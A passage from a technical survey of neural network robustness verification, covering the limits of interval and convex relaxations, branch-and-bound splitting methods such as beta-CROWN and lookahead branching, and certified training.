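Even without splitting into cases, the new method beats the best earlier result on all five networks. It takes about as long as SDP-CROWN or less on MNIST, and about three times as long on CIFAR-10. It also proves more than BICCOS, which does split, in much less time. So for Euclidean balls, describing the set better helped more than a search that starts from boxes.

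In these runs, the affine-image condition applied only to the first layer, so the gains come from that layer's exact shape and from the free slopes. When Chiu and colleagues compared the bounds themselves, freeing the slopes tightened SDP-CROWN's bounds, the affine image tightened them further, and optimising the scales gave the tightest bounds.

On nine other networks, trained so that their outputs change slowly, SDP-CROWN already came close to the upper limit set by the attack, and the new method added 2 to 11.5 percentage points. Multiplying the layers' largest stretch factors verified 29% to 77.5% of images on those nine networks, but 0% on the five in the table.

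The perturbations in these tests are small. A Euclidean radius of 0.25 spread evenly over an MNIST image changes each pixel by less than 0.01, while the pixel-by-pixel tests on MNIST described earlier often allowed changes of 0.1 or more. The five networks are also small, with fewer than 7,000 hidden neurons each. A full semidefinite program might still be possible at that size, but the comparison does not include one, so it is unclear how much less tight the matrix test is in exchange for needing less computation. The method currently supports only ReLU networks.

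## Which functions a relaxation can bound exactly

Many networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation may give exact bounds for one and loose bounds for another. If the bounds are loose for every network that computes the function, neither redesign nor retraining can remove the error completely.

Take the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls along 1 − x until x = 1, and stays at 0 from there on. Both of these networks compute it:

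1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1),

ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x in [0, 2], the true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives 1 − [0, 2] + [0, 1] = [−1, 2] for the sum and ReLU([−1, 1]) = [0, 1], which is exact, for the nested network. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, make the same point with another pair of networks for this function. For inputs in [0, 1], the interval bounds of those networks are [0, 1.5] and [0, 1].

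In their 2023 paper on expressivity, Baader and colleagues call a relaxation precise for a network only if it gives the network's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. Below, we use "exact" in the same sense, except where we name a single region.

### Intervals can approximate any continuous function

The 2019 paper proves that intervals can come as close as one likes. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and let δ be any positive error. Then some ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of f's true minimum and maximum, on every box in the region. The proof builds the network in four steps:

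1. Cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2, so that f is its minimum plus the sum of its slices.
2. Lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points.
3. For each slice, add up "bumps", which are small networks that equal 1 on a block of the grid where f lies above the slice and drop to 0 before the next grid points.
4. Clip each sum at 1, so that interval analysis never assigns a slice more than its own height.

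On any box, interval bounds are then exact for most slices, because f lies either well above or well below them. At most two slices near each end of the range can lose precision, each by at most δ/2.

The paper's example is f(x) = 3x − x³ on [−2, 2], with five slices of height 0.8, which gives δ = 1.6. On the box [−1, 1], f ranges over [−2, 2] and the network's interval bounds are [−2, 1.2]. The upper bound can fall below the maximum of f because the network only approximates f, but the bounds are sound for the network itself.

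Since intervals are looser than the other common relaxations, the theorem also holds for those. But it gives no training method, and the network can be enormous. For a 28 × 28 image, even a grid that splits each pixel's range in two has 2^784 cells, or about 10^236.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to sigmoid, tanh and most other activation functions in use. It requires that copies of the activation can be combined into an increasing function that levels off in both directions. For ReLU, one such function is ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)). Multiplying the function's input by a large number makes it approach a step, and the bumps can be built from these steps.

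Wang and colleagues also ask whether a faster construction exists. Suppose a network has inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, and the task is to find both ends of its output range to within δ. If δ is at least 1/2, answering 0.5 for both ends always works. For any smaller δ, they prove that the task is strictly harder than the NP-complete problems, assuming that coNP is not contained in NP. Interval analysis is fast, so a fast way to convert the network into one with nearly exact interval bounds would give a fast solution to this task. So under the same assumption, no fast conversion works for every network, even if the original network is robust.

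### Why intervals are never exact for |x|

The error δ can be arbitrarily small, but for many functions it cannot be zero. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves this for functions that return to an earlier value. If a ReLU network outputs v at every point of a closed and bounded set N, then some box strictly inside the smallest box around N has interval bounds that include v.

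Let N contain only −1 and 1, where |x| = 1. For any network that computes |x|, the theorem gives an interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 whose computed bounds include 1. These bounds are not exact, because |x| is below 1 everywhere on [a, b].

The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows where the error arises. Its hidden values are (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1, and the coordinates of their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), also sum to 1. For inputs in [−0.5, 0.5], interval analysis allows each ReLU to take any value in [0, 0.5] independently. This includes the midpoint, so the upper bound is 1 instead of 0.5. The proof goes through a network's operations one by one and shows that no arrangement of them avoids this problem.

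Intervals therefore cannot fully verify a classifier of even three points. Suppose −2 and 2 have negative labels and 0 has a positive one. The function 1 − |x| has the correct sign at every distance below 1 from each point. Any network with this property must output 0 at −1 and 1, because its sign changes there. By the theorem, some box strictly between −1 and 1 has interval bounds that include 0, so intervals cannot prove that the output is positive on that box.

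This limit rules out only a single network that intervals can verify at every radius up to 1. For a fixed radius of 0.99, the function 1 − |x| stays at least 0.01 away from zero around all three points, so the approximation theorem with δ = 0.005 gives a network that intervals can verify at that radius.

With only one hidden layer, the limit also applies at fixed radii. Mirman and colleagues place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels of −1 and 1 that the network must output exactly. If there are at least 2/α + 5 points (rounded up), intervals cannot prove that any such network is robust at radius α around all of them. The threshold is 9 points for a radius of 0.5 and 25 for a radius of 0.1. Ordinary approximation needs only one hidden layer, so proofs with intervals require more depth. In a single layer, each change in the function's direction requires more ReLUs, whose slopes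 can cancel in the output while their interval widths add up. A second layer can clip the values before the widths accumulate.

### Functions of one variable

Tighter relaxations can bound more functions exactly. The table gives results from Baader and colleagues' 2023 paper for piecewise linear functions of one variable. "Yes" means that every function of that type can be computed by a finite ReLU network that the relaxation bounds exactly.

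| Relaxation | Increasing or decreasing | Convex | Any piecewise linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No |
| One lower line, slope always 0 or always 1 | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
| All neurons of a layer jointly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For increasing functions, the construction uses nested ReLUs. The network

β − ReLU(β − β ReLU(x − p)/(q − p))

is 0 up to x = p, rises to β at x = q, and stays there. The inner ReLU cuts off values below 0 and the outer one cuts off values above β, so intervals are exact. Any increasing piecewise linear function is a constant plus a sum of such steps. All the steps are lowest at the left end of an interval and highest at the right end, so adding their separate bounds loses nothing.

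The triangle relaxation can exactly bound a convex function such as |x|, which intervals cannot do because the function falls and then rises. Such a function is a linear term plus a positive multiple of a ReLU for each point where the slope changes. On any interval, each triangle's lower boundary is the ReLU itself and its upper boundary is the chord. The lower boundaries add up to the function, and the chords add up to the function's own chord, which is highest at one of the ends. Both output bounds are therefore exact.

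This argument still works if any of the ReLUs face left instead of right, with the linear term adjusted to match, so a function with n changes of slope has 2^n suitable networks of this form. Baader and colleagues prove that if the lower slope is always 0, only one network of a similar form works, in which every ReLU faces away from the function's minimum. On [−1, 1], for example, slope 0 gives a lower bound of −1 for 2ReLU(x) − x but the exact bound of 0 for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), although both networks compute |x|. Replacing each ReLU(x) with x + ReLU(−x) swaps the roles of slopes 0 and 1, so a verifier that always uses slope 1 can bound the same functions exactly.

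### Why no network for the maximum is exact

With two inputs, the triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound even the simple function max(x1, x2). In the running example, it gave an upper bound of 1.5 on the unit square, using the network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network, however deep or wide, makes the triangle relaxation exact for this function. The maximum is convex and never decreases in either input, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its true range.

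The proof supposes that an exact network exists and reduces it to the one in the running example:

1. *Zoom in.* A finite ReLU network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear. Some point on the diagonal x1 = x2 therefore has a small square around it in which every neuron either is stable or switches exactly on the diagonal.
2. *Absorb the stable neurons.* On this square they are linear, so they can join the affine maps around them. The input of every remaining neuron changes sign only where z = x1 − x2 does.
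3. *Collapse the layers.* Any weighted sum of ReLUs that all switch at z = 0 equals γz + αReLU(z) for some γ and α. So does a ReLU applied to such a sum. Each replacement leaves the triangle bounds as tight as before or tighter, and repeating it reduces the network to b + w1x1 + w2x2 + αReLU(x1 − x2).
4. *Identify what is left.* For this expression to equal the maximum, b and w1 must be 0, and w2 and α must be 1. The result is x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), which the triangle does not bound exactly.

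No step makes the bounds looser, so the original network cannot be exact either. On a square of side s centred on the diagonal, the final network's upper bound is too high by s/2. This is consistent with the approximation theorem, since the error goes to zero as the square shrinks. The proof only shows that every network has some square, possibly a tiny one, on which the triangle's bound is too high.

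Since the triangle is the tightest single-neuron relaxation, the result holds for all the others. The cut c ≤ 1 − x2 gave an exact upper bound on x2 + c over the unit square. More generally, the convex hull of all triples (x1, x2, c) gives exact upper and lower bounds on x2 + c over any box. No single-neuron relaxation can do this for any network that computes the maximum.

### Relaxing a whole layer jointly

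A network with one hidden layer has an output that is linear in that layer, so the joint hull of the layer's inputs and outputs always gives exact bounds. With a second hidden layer this guarantee disappears. Mao and colleagues show it with inputs in [−1, 1]² and the hidden values

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5),

u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, using four more ReLUs.

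The inputs to the two ReLUs add up to −2x1 − 1, which is at most 1. If u1 and u2 are both positive, their sum is also at most 1, so the output, 2 − u1 − u2, is at least 1. If either is 0, its own term contributes 1. The true minimum is therefore 1.

The input (−1, −1) gives the hidden values (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the rest of the network returns 0. No input produces (1, 1). The midpoint of the two inputs, (−1, 0), gives the hidden values (0.5, 0.5) and an output of 1. A relaxation that treats one layer at a time must include (1, 1) and cannot exclude it when it computes later layers. The relaxation's lower bound on the output is therefore at most 0, even if it uses the convex hull of the entire layer.

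Multiplying the output weights by a constant makes this error arbitrarily large. But this also enlarges the true range, so Mao and colleagues give another construction for the relative error. Its second part outputs values near zero on every hidden value the network can produce, but large values elsewhere in the hull of those values. The computed range can then be arbitrarily many times wider than the true one.

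### Spanning several layers

A relaxation could avoid this failure by enclosing several consecutive layers in one hull. If the hull covers the whole network, it contains both the inputs and the final output and is exact. Mao and colleagues prove that covering a fixed fraction of the layers is not enough if that fraction is below 100%, because one can always add layers that change nothing.

Their convention counts affine maps and ReLUs as separate layers, so the example has five layers, two that produce (u1, u2) and three that follow. If a relaxation may span 90% of the layers, inserting 55 identity layers after (u1, u2) brings the depth to 60 and lets each hull span 54 layers. No stretch of 54 layers can then include layers from both the original first part and the original last part. The only information that passes between these parts is a convex set of values for (u1, u2), which again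 contains (1, 1), and the lower bound is still at most 0.

Mao and colleagues call this result the universal convex barrier and argue that "single-neuron barrier" is a misnomer. They prove a version for sigmoid and tanh, in which the inserted layers carry forward two reachable hidden values together with their midpoint, which no input can produce. They checked their proofs with Lean, a programming language for formal proofs.

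The theorem shows that for each fraction some network defeats it, not that a single network defeats them all. A verifier could also recognise and delete identity layers, which would restore the five-layer network. The theorem also does not directly limit constraints that span the whole network. Mao and colleagues class GCP-CROWN's cuts as a looser version of the whole-network hull. The obstacle for such methods is the NP-hardness of verification.

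### Rewriting a network to make its bounds exact

Mao and colleagues also have a positive result. For any ReLU network and any one input region, there is another network that agrees with it on that region and that a joint relaxation of each layer bounds exactly. Let m and n be the true minimum and maximum of an output y over the region. The new network ends with the extra step

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n),

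which leaves every value between m and n unchanged and clips the rest. The difference between the two ReLUs always lies between 0 and n − m, and this is a pair of linear inequalities, so the hull of the layer satisfies them too. However loose the bounds on y were, the final bounds are m and n. In the example, where the output ranges over [1, 2], the clip raises the lower bound from 0 to 1.

The construction uses the exact bounds m and n, and anyone who knows them has no need of a verifier. Mao and colleagues accept that the method is impractical and present the theorem as a statement about expressive power. They take it to show that every continuous piecewise linear function has a network that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly, while single-neuron relaxations cannot do this even for the maximum function.

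That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the two theorems make different demands. The impossibility proof for the maximum requires exact bounds on every box, while the rewriting theorem fixes one region in advance. With the region fixed, even intervals succeed if the clip nests its ReLUs:

m + ReLU(n − m − ReLU(n − y)).

For the maximum on the unit square, m = 0 and n = 1. Interval arithmetic first bounds y = x2 + c to [0, 2], and the nested clip reduces this to [0, 1], which is exact. On the smaller square [0, 0.5]², the same network's interval bounds are still [0, 1], although the true maximum never exceeds 0.5.

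Mao and colleagues' case study of the maximum is better evidence for multi-neuron relaxations because it does not use the answer. They compute the maximum of d inputs by comparing two values at a time, as in max(max(x1, x2), x3). Relaxing one ReLU per layer together with all of that layer's inputs gives exact bounds on the unit cube for every d. The comparisons can be bounded one at a time because each new input is independent of the maximum so far. A verifier that relies on single-neuron relaxations would need to split this problem into cases.

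### Constructed networks and trained networks

The impossibility proofs all show that a bad case exists, but not how often such cases occur among trained networks or how large the error is on any one of them. A verifier also rarely needs exact bounds, only bounds tight enough to prove the property in question.

Mirman and colleagues suggest that their theorems help explain why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 had stalled at about 60% when ordinary accuracy exceeded 95%. The three-point theorem is weak support for this, because it concerns radii arbitrarily close to half the distance between points, while the standard tests fix one small radius. If any continuous classifier is accurate and robust at that radius, the approximation theorem guarantees that some ReLU network is equally accurate on the test images and verifiable with intervals. According to the 2019 paper, failure to find such a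 network means that either the chosen network was too small or the training did not succeed. The paper does not establish how large the network must be or how hard it is to find.

How much a relaxation loses on trained networks has to be measured. For Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, which has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, the best certified error is at least 29 percentage points above the true error. A joint hull of that layer would be exact, so this gap comes entirely from relaxing the neurons separately. Computing the joint hull directly could mean considering up to 2^500 combinations of active and inactive neurons.

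## Splitting a problem into cases

A verifier that cannot prove a property over the whole input region can split the problem into cases and try to prove each separately, a method called branch and bound. Each split fixes an unstable neuron as on or off, so only the remaining unstable neurons need to be relaxed.

In the running example, one split at a = 0 is enough. The two outputs are x1 and a when a ≥ 0, and x2 and −a when a ≤ 0. All four expressions are linear and range over exactly [0, 1], so the upper bound on the maximum falls from 1.5 to its true value, 1.

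### The algorithm

To prove that a margin is positive, the verifier takes these steps:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If it is positive, the property holds.
2. Otherwise, run the network on the input at which the bound is lowest. If the real margin there is zero or negative, the property is false.
3. Choose an unstable neuron and split the problem into a case where it is on and a case where it is off.
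4. Bound each case using the new constraint, and discard it if the bound is positive or the case contains no inputs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the remaining cases until none are left.

With n unstable ReLUs, reaching any final case takes at most n splits. Each final case is a linear program, which gives an exact bound, so the verifier is complete. It can also stop early, because the lowest bound among the current cases is a sound bound for the whole region.

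A verifier can split the inputs instead of the neurons. To prove that the maximum never exceeds 1.2, it could divide the unit square into quarters. The bound on the upper right quarter is then 1.25, still above 1.2, but dividing that quarter again lowers it to 1.125. The proof takes seven boxes, compared with two cases when splitting at a = 0. Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs but becomes intractable for images, according to *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026).

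### Split constraints as multipliers

A linear program can include a constraint such as a ≥ 0, but backward substitution does not use it. In the case a ≥ 0, the absolute difference is a. Substituting x1 − x2 for a and minimising over the square gives −1 at the input (0, 1), which is outside this case. No unstable neuron is left, so the verifier could not tighten the bound by splitting further.

*Beta-CROWN* solves this with the kind of multiplier already used for cuts. Since a ≥ 0 in this case, subtracting βa cannot raise the output for any β ≥ 0:

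a ≥ a − βa = (1 − β)a ≥ −|1 − β|.

Setting β = 0 gives the old bound of −1, and setting β = 1 gives the exact bound of 0. In a larger network, the backward pass subtracts β from the coefficient of each neuron fixed as on and adds β for each neuron fixed as off. As with cuts, gradient search adjusts the β values together with the slopes α. If the pre-activation bounds are fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program that uses the triangle relaxation and the split constraints.

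The multipliers also let the verifier detect empty cases, which no network input can satisfy. Suppose another neuron has the input b = −a − 0.5. Then a and b cannot both be non-negative. In the case that assumes they are, subtracting βa + βb, which equals −0.5β, raises the lower bound by 0.5β. The bound grows without limit as β increases, so the verifier can discard the case. CROWN without multipliers cannot detect empty cases, so a complete verifier built on it also needs a linear programming solver.

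Splitting a ReLU at 0 makes it linear in each case, but a smooth activation remains nonlinear after any number of splits, so the gap between its bounding lines shrinks without reaching zero. GenBaB, published in 2025, extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) cites GenBaB's proof that neuron splits are sound and describes the general form of a split, in which each case receives part of the neuron's pre-activation interval. A narrower interval allows tighter lines. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the least-area lines are 0.055 apart. Splitting at 0 reduces the average gap to 0.041, and further splits at −1 and 1 reduce it to 0.012 or less.

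### Fewer cases or faster cases

A tighter relaxation proves more cases without further splits, but it takes longer on each one. In a larger version of the running example, either effect can determine which relaxation is faster overall. The network adds up the maxima of 20 separate pairs of inputs, each input in [0, 1], so its true maximum is 20. With the triangle relaxation, each pair contributes 1.5 to the upper bound before its neuron is split and 1 afterwards.

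Suppose a tighter relaxation lowers the 1.5 to 1.1 but takes 0.1 seconds per case instead of 0.001. If every path needs k splits, the verifier must compute 2^(k+1) − 1 bounds, including bounds for cases it later splits.

| Limit to prove | Splits per path, triangle | Total time, triangle | Splits per path, tighter | Total time, tighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0.001 s | 0 | 0.1 s |
| 22 | 16 | 131 s | 0 | 0.1 s |
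| 20.4 | 20 | 35 minutes | 16 | 3.6 hours |

The tighter relaxation is faster only for the limit of 22. Because it takes 100 times as long per case, it has to avoid about seven splits on every path to be as fast as the looser one. For the limit of 20.4 it avoids four. Real search trees are less regular than this, but the tighter relaxation is still faster only if it reduces the number of cases by a larger factor than it increases the time per case.

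*Beta-CROWN* reports both quantities for 100 robustness properties of a small CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per property. The last column shows the average time divided by the average number of cases.

| Method | Average cases | Average time | Timed out | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs with triangles | 1,021 | 2,368 s | 36% | 2.3 s |
| BDD+, a dual method on graphics processors | 195,480 | 808 s | 20% | 0.004 s |
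| Active sets, tighter than the triangle | 12,005 | 382 s | 7% | 0.03 s |
| Xu and colleagues, without split constraints | 119,523 | 695 s | 17% | 0.006 s |
| β-CROWN | 509,609 | 226 s | 6% | 0.0004 s |

The active-set method took about 8 times as long per case as BDD+ but needed only a sixteenth as many cases, so it halved the total time. β-CROWN was faster still, even though it used a looser relaxation and 42 times as many cases as the active-set method, because each case took less than half a millisecond.

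These averages are not strictly comparable, because most of the baseline times come from the teams that built those methods, who used different hardware. The linear programming verifier also ran out of time on 36 properties, which kept its count of cases low. If each timeout counts as a full hour, timeouts account for 216 seconds of β-CROWN's 226-second average, so the averages mostly reflect how many properties each method left undecided.

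Splitting with a loose relaxation can also prove more than a tight relaxation without splits. On a small convolutional MNIST network, the tight relaxations OptC2V and PRIMA proved 43.6% and 59.8% of images robust. β-CROWN, which splits with a loose relaxation, proved 72.7% in an average of 7 seconds per image when stopped early. An attack had shown that no verifier could prove more than 73.2%. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, a tight semidefinite method proved 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN proved 70.5% and took 21 seconds per image.

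Akinwande and colleagues measured the trade-off for networks that control physical systems. On a model of a unicycle with four state variables, tighter relaxations reduced the volume of the computed set by a factor of 3.3 but took 88 seconds instead of 12. That reduction is only about 26% along each of the four axes. The team's verifier, CLIPPER, uses the faster relaxation and splits to recover accuracy. It can split the system's state both at the start and at later time steps. With 96 cases in each test, splitting later states reduced the size of the final set by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 on two benchmarks and took 15% to 25% longer.

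### Tightening earlier layers after a split

A split narrows the set of possible inputs, so it could improve the bounds on many other neurons. Verifiers based on β-CROWN usually keep the pre-activation bounds computed at the start, because updating them for every case takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where a full update can take 10 seconds per case. The update takes 0.3 seconds if the verifier keeps each neuron's linear bounds and only re-evaluates them over a smaller input box.

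A method called relaxed clipping produces the smaller box. It takes a linear constraint that every remaining point must satisfy, sets all inputs but one to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy, and solves for the limit on the last input. The earlier proof that the maximum cannot reach 1.2 used this step to raise the lower limit of both inputs to 0.4.

Relaxed clipping gains nothing from the constraint a ≥ 0. This cuts the unit square along its diagonal, but the smallest box around the remaining half is still the whole square. Zhou and colleagues' other method, complete clipping, applies the constraint directly to each neuron's bound. Suppose a neuron computes 2x1 − x2, which is at least −1 over the square. With a multiplier β for a ≥ 0,

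2x1 − x2 ≥ (2 − β)x1 + (β − 1)x2,

and for any β between 1 and 2 the right-hand side is at least 0, which is the exact minimum for this case.

The best multiplier β for one constraint can be found without gradient search. The lower bound is a concave, piecewise linear function of β, and its slope changes only where an input's coefficient becomes zero, here at β = 1 and β = 2. Sorting these points and finding the peak takes O(n log n) time for n inputs. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, each round took 0.0028 seconds, while a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds and gave similar accuracy.

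Zhou and colleagues report that clipping reduced the number of cases by as much as 96% on some problems and consistently verified more properties on competition benchmarks. Even a 96% reduction saves time only if each case takes less than 25 times as long as it would without clipping, so the fast updates matter.

### Partition complexity

Mao and colleagues compare relaxations by the number of cases they need, regardless of running time. Their measure, partition complexity, is the largest number of final cases over all possible orders of splits. A case is final only when its bounds are guaranteed to be exact. For single-neuron relaxations, Mao and colleagues require every neuron to be stable. With a joint relaxation of each layer, splitting can stop earlier, once the case's input region and the set of values it produces at every layer are convex polytopes. The joint hulls then add no impossible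 values.

The paper proves that the joint relaxation's partition complexity is never higher than that of a single-neuron relaxation. Any case with only stable neurons also satisfies the joint relaxation's stopping rule, so splitting further can turn any of the joint relaxation's search trees into one for a single-neuron relaxation. The introduction calls the joint relaxation's complexity "strictly lower", but the theorem allows the two to be equal, as they are when a network has no unstable neurons and both methods need one case.

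The number of cases can differ exponentially. For a network that finds the maximum of d inputs by comparing two values at a time, the single-neuron relaxation needs 2^(d−1) cases, while the joint relaxation needs only one.

This gap depends heavily on the order of the splits and on the stopping rule. Suppose a verifier only has to prove that the maximum never exceeds 1, and it splits the last comparison first. If x_d is the larger value, the output is x_d, which is at most 1, so the verifier can close the case while the earlier neurons are still unstable. Otherwise the output is the maximum of the other d − 1 inputs, and the verifier repeats the step on those. It needs d cases in total, so ten inputs require 10 cases instead of 512.

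Partition complexity does not show which relaxation is faster in practice. It counts splits in the worst order, while a real verifier searches for a good one. It also requires exact bounds, although a proof can stop once the bound is good enough. It excludes the time needed to compute a joint hull or to check that a set is a convex polytope. Mao and colleagues leave a practical algorithm to future work.

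### Choosing what to split

A common rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) shortlists splits with BaBSR, then tries each one and measures the actual improvement. On the CIFAR-10 network above, replacing BaBSR with FSB cut β-CROWN's average from 509,609 cases to 208,018 and its time from 226 to 118 seconds.

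Li and colleagues' method, DRG-BaB, uses the failed proof to choose the next split. It takes the corner of the input box where the linear lower bound on the margin is smallest. If the real network satisfies the property at that input, the proof fails there because the relaxation is too loose. DRG-BaB then looks for the neurons whose relaxation errors at that input lower the bound most.

For example, suppose one neuron has pre-activation bounds [−2, 18], another has [−4, 4], and both have equal weight in the output. The first neuron's triangle has more than twice the area. But if their inputs in the failed proof are 8 and 0, the upper lines are 1 unit above the first ReLU and 2 units above the second, so splitting the second neuron removes the larger error.

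DRG-BaB multiplies this gap by the size of the neuron's coefficient. It considers only neurons for which the bound uses the upper line, because the verifier can already adjust the slope of the lower line. The table gives the average number of cases, with the average time in brackets.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
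| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

DRG-BaB beat BaBSR on two networks and lost on the other two, while FSB needed the fewest cases on all four and the least time on three. On the wide network, DRG-BaB had a higher average number of cases than BaBSR but a lower median (4 compared with 5), so a few hard problems account for the higher average. On the deep network, DRG-BaB needed only about 1/200 as many cases as BaBSR but took only 28% less time, presumably because both methods spend most of their time on the same work.

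Restricting the score to the upper line reduced the number of cases. When Li and colleagues counted errors from both lines, the average number of cases on the base network rose from 578 to 43,855 among the properties that both versions solved.

FSB simulates one split ahead, but Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulate two in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*. Because this takes longer, they do it only near the top of the search, where a poor choice affects every later case, and for only 10 to 15 candidate neurons. In Marabou, the score depends on how many other neurons become stable. A split that stabilises p neurons in one case and q in the other scores pq/(p + q + 1). This favours balanced splits, since five neurons in each case score 2.3, while nine in one and one in the other score 0.8. The simulation can also show that a neuron is on in both cases, which means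 it is on in the original problem too.

The headline result is a 57% increase in solved problems, from 30 to 47 of 235, on a benchmark about patterns of neuron activation. Across all six Marabou benchmarks, adding lookahead to BaBSR raised the total from 1,192 to 1,228 of 2,355. The headline gain also depended on the lookahead depth. The method solved 47 problems at a depth of 5, but 36 at a depth of 4 or 6.

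In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved two more problems than FSB across six networks. On true properties that needed splitting, it was 15% to 24% faster on average, depending on the network. It helps mainly on hard problems. In Marabou, it increased the solving time for one easy problem from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, but reduced the time for a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds, including 7 seconds spent on lookahead.

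### Exponential growth in the worst case

For some problems, the number of cases grows exponentially no matter which splits are used. In the network that adds up 20 maxima, a verifier that uses only triangles must split all 20 neurons on every path, in any order, to prove the limit of 20.4. This leaves 2^20 final cases, about a million, and each additional pair of inputs doubles the number. A thousand times more computing power would allow only about ten more pairs.

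The verifier could handle this network easily by bounding each pair separately, or by adding the cut c ≤ 1 − x2 for every pair, which proves the limit without splitting. But unless P = NP, no polynomial-time relaxation and splitting rule can keep the number of cases polynomial for every network, because the underlying problem is NP-complete.

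## Training networks to suit a relaxation

A relaxation is tighter on some networks than on others, so one can also train the network to suit the relaxation. Certified training does this by minimising the relaxation's upper bound on a network's worst-case loss. The resulting networks are much easier to verify, but they make more mistakes on unperturbed inputs.

### A loss built from bounds

The usual training loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, depends only on the margins m_j of the correct class over each other class j:

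loss = ln(1 + Σ e^(−m_j)).

The loss falls as any margin rises, so substituting a verifier's lower bounds for the margins gives an upper bound on the loss at every input in the ball. Adversarial training uses the margins at the worst input an attack finds, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

In the running example, let the maximum be the score of the correct class and the absolute difference be the score of the other class. The true margin is at least 0, so the worst-case loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The triangle's margin bound of −0.5 gives a loss bound of 0.97, and the interval bound of −1 gives 1.31. An attack that stopped at the centre of the square would give a loss of 0.47.

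Gradient descent can improve these bounds by adjusting the network's weights, as α-CROWN does by adjusting the slopes. Starting at the full radius tends to make training unstable. Gowal and colleagues raised the radius from 0 over hundreds of passes through the data, while shifting the emphasis from the ordinary loss to the bound (described in Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*).

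### What changes in the network

A linear classifier shows the effect on the weights. Over a ball of radius ε around x, the smallest margin is

w·x + b − ε(|w1| + … + |wn|).

Increasing a positive weight w_i by a small amount changes the bound by (x_i − ε) times that amount. If input i supports the correct class by less than ε on average, training shrinks its weight to 0. The classifier then ignores faint patterns that would have helped it on unperturbed images, even though the bound is exact.

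In deeper layers, the interval loss also penalises weights whose effects would cancel in the real network, because the interval's radius grows with |W|. The loss affects the biases too. Suppose a ReLU's input ranges over [b − 1, b + 1]. The interval for its output has width 2 if the neuron is always on, b + 1 if it is unstable, and 0 if it is always off. Lowering b can narrow this interval, so the loss tends to switch off any neuron that the classifier does not need. This agrees with *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, which found that certified networks have sparser activations.

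The training method IBP-R adds to the adversarial loss a penalty on |l|u, which is twice the area of each unstable neuron's triangle. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that it reached an average verified accuracy of 60.8% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. A network with the same architecture but only adversarial training reached 1.2% on the first 500 test images. The two networks had different training schedules, but the size of the gap suggests that smaller triangles account for much of the improvement.

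### Tighter relaxations that train worse

Tighter relaxations often train worse networks, even though they estimate the worst-case loss more closely. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same networks with five relaxations and verified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The tightness score in the table measures how many images a relaxation can verify across a range of radii on a normally trained MNIST network. The last two columns give verified accuracy after certified training.

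| Relaxation | Tightness score | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| Hybrid box | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN with interval pre-activation bounds | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% | Out of memory |

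The hybrid box handles affine layers exactly, as a zonotope does, but replaces the output of each unstable ReLU with a new interval. It is never looser than plain intervals, so on any given network it can verify every image that plain intervals can. The best weights for the hybrid box must therefore be at least as good as the best weights for intervals. Since training with the hybrid box gave a worse result, gradient descent must have failed to find those weights.

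### Continuity and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the bound, viewed as a function of the network's weights.

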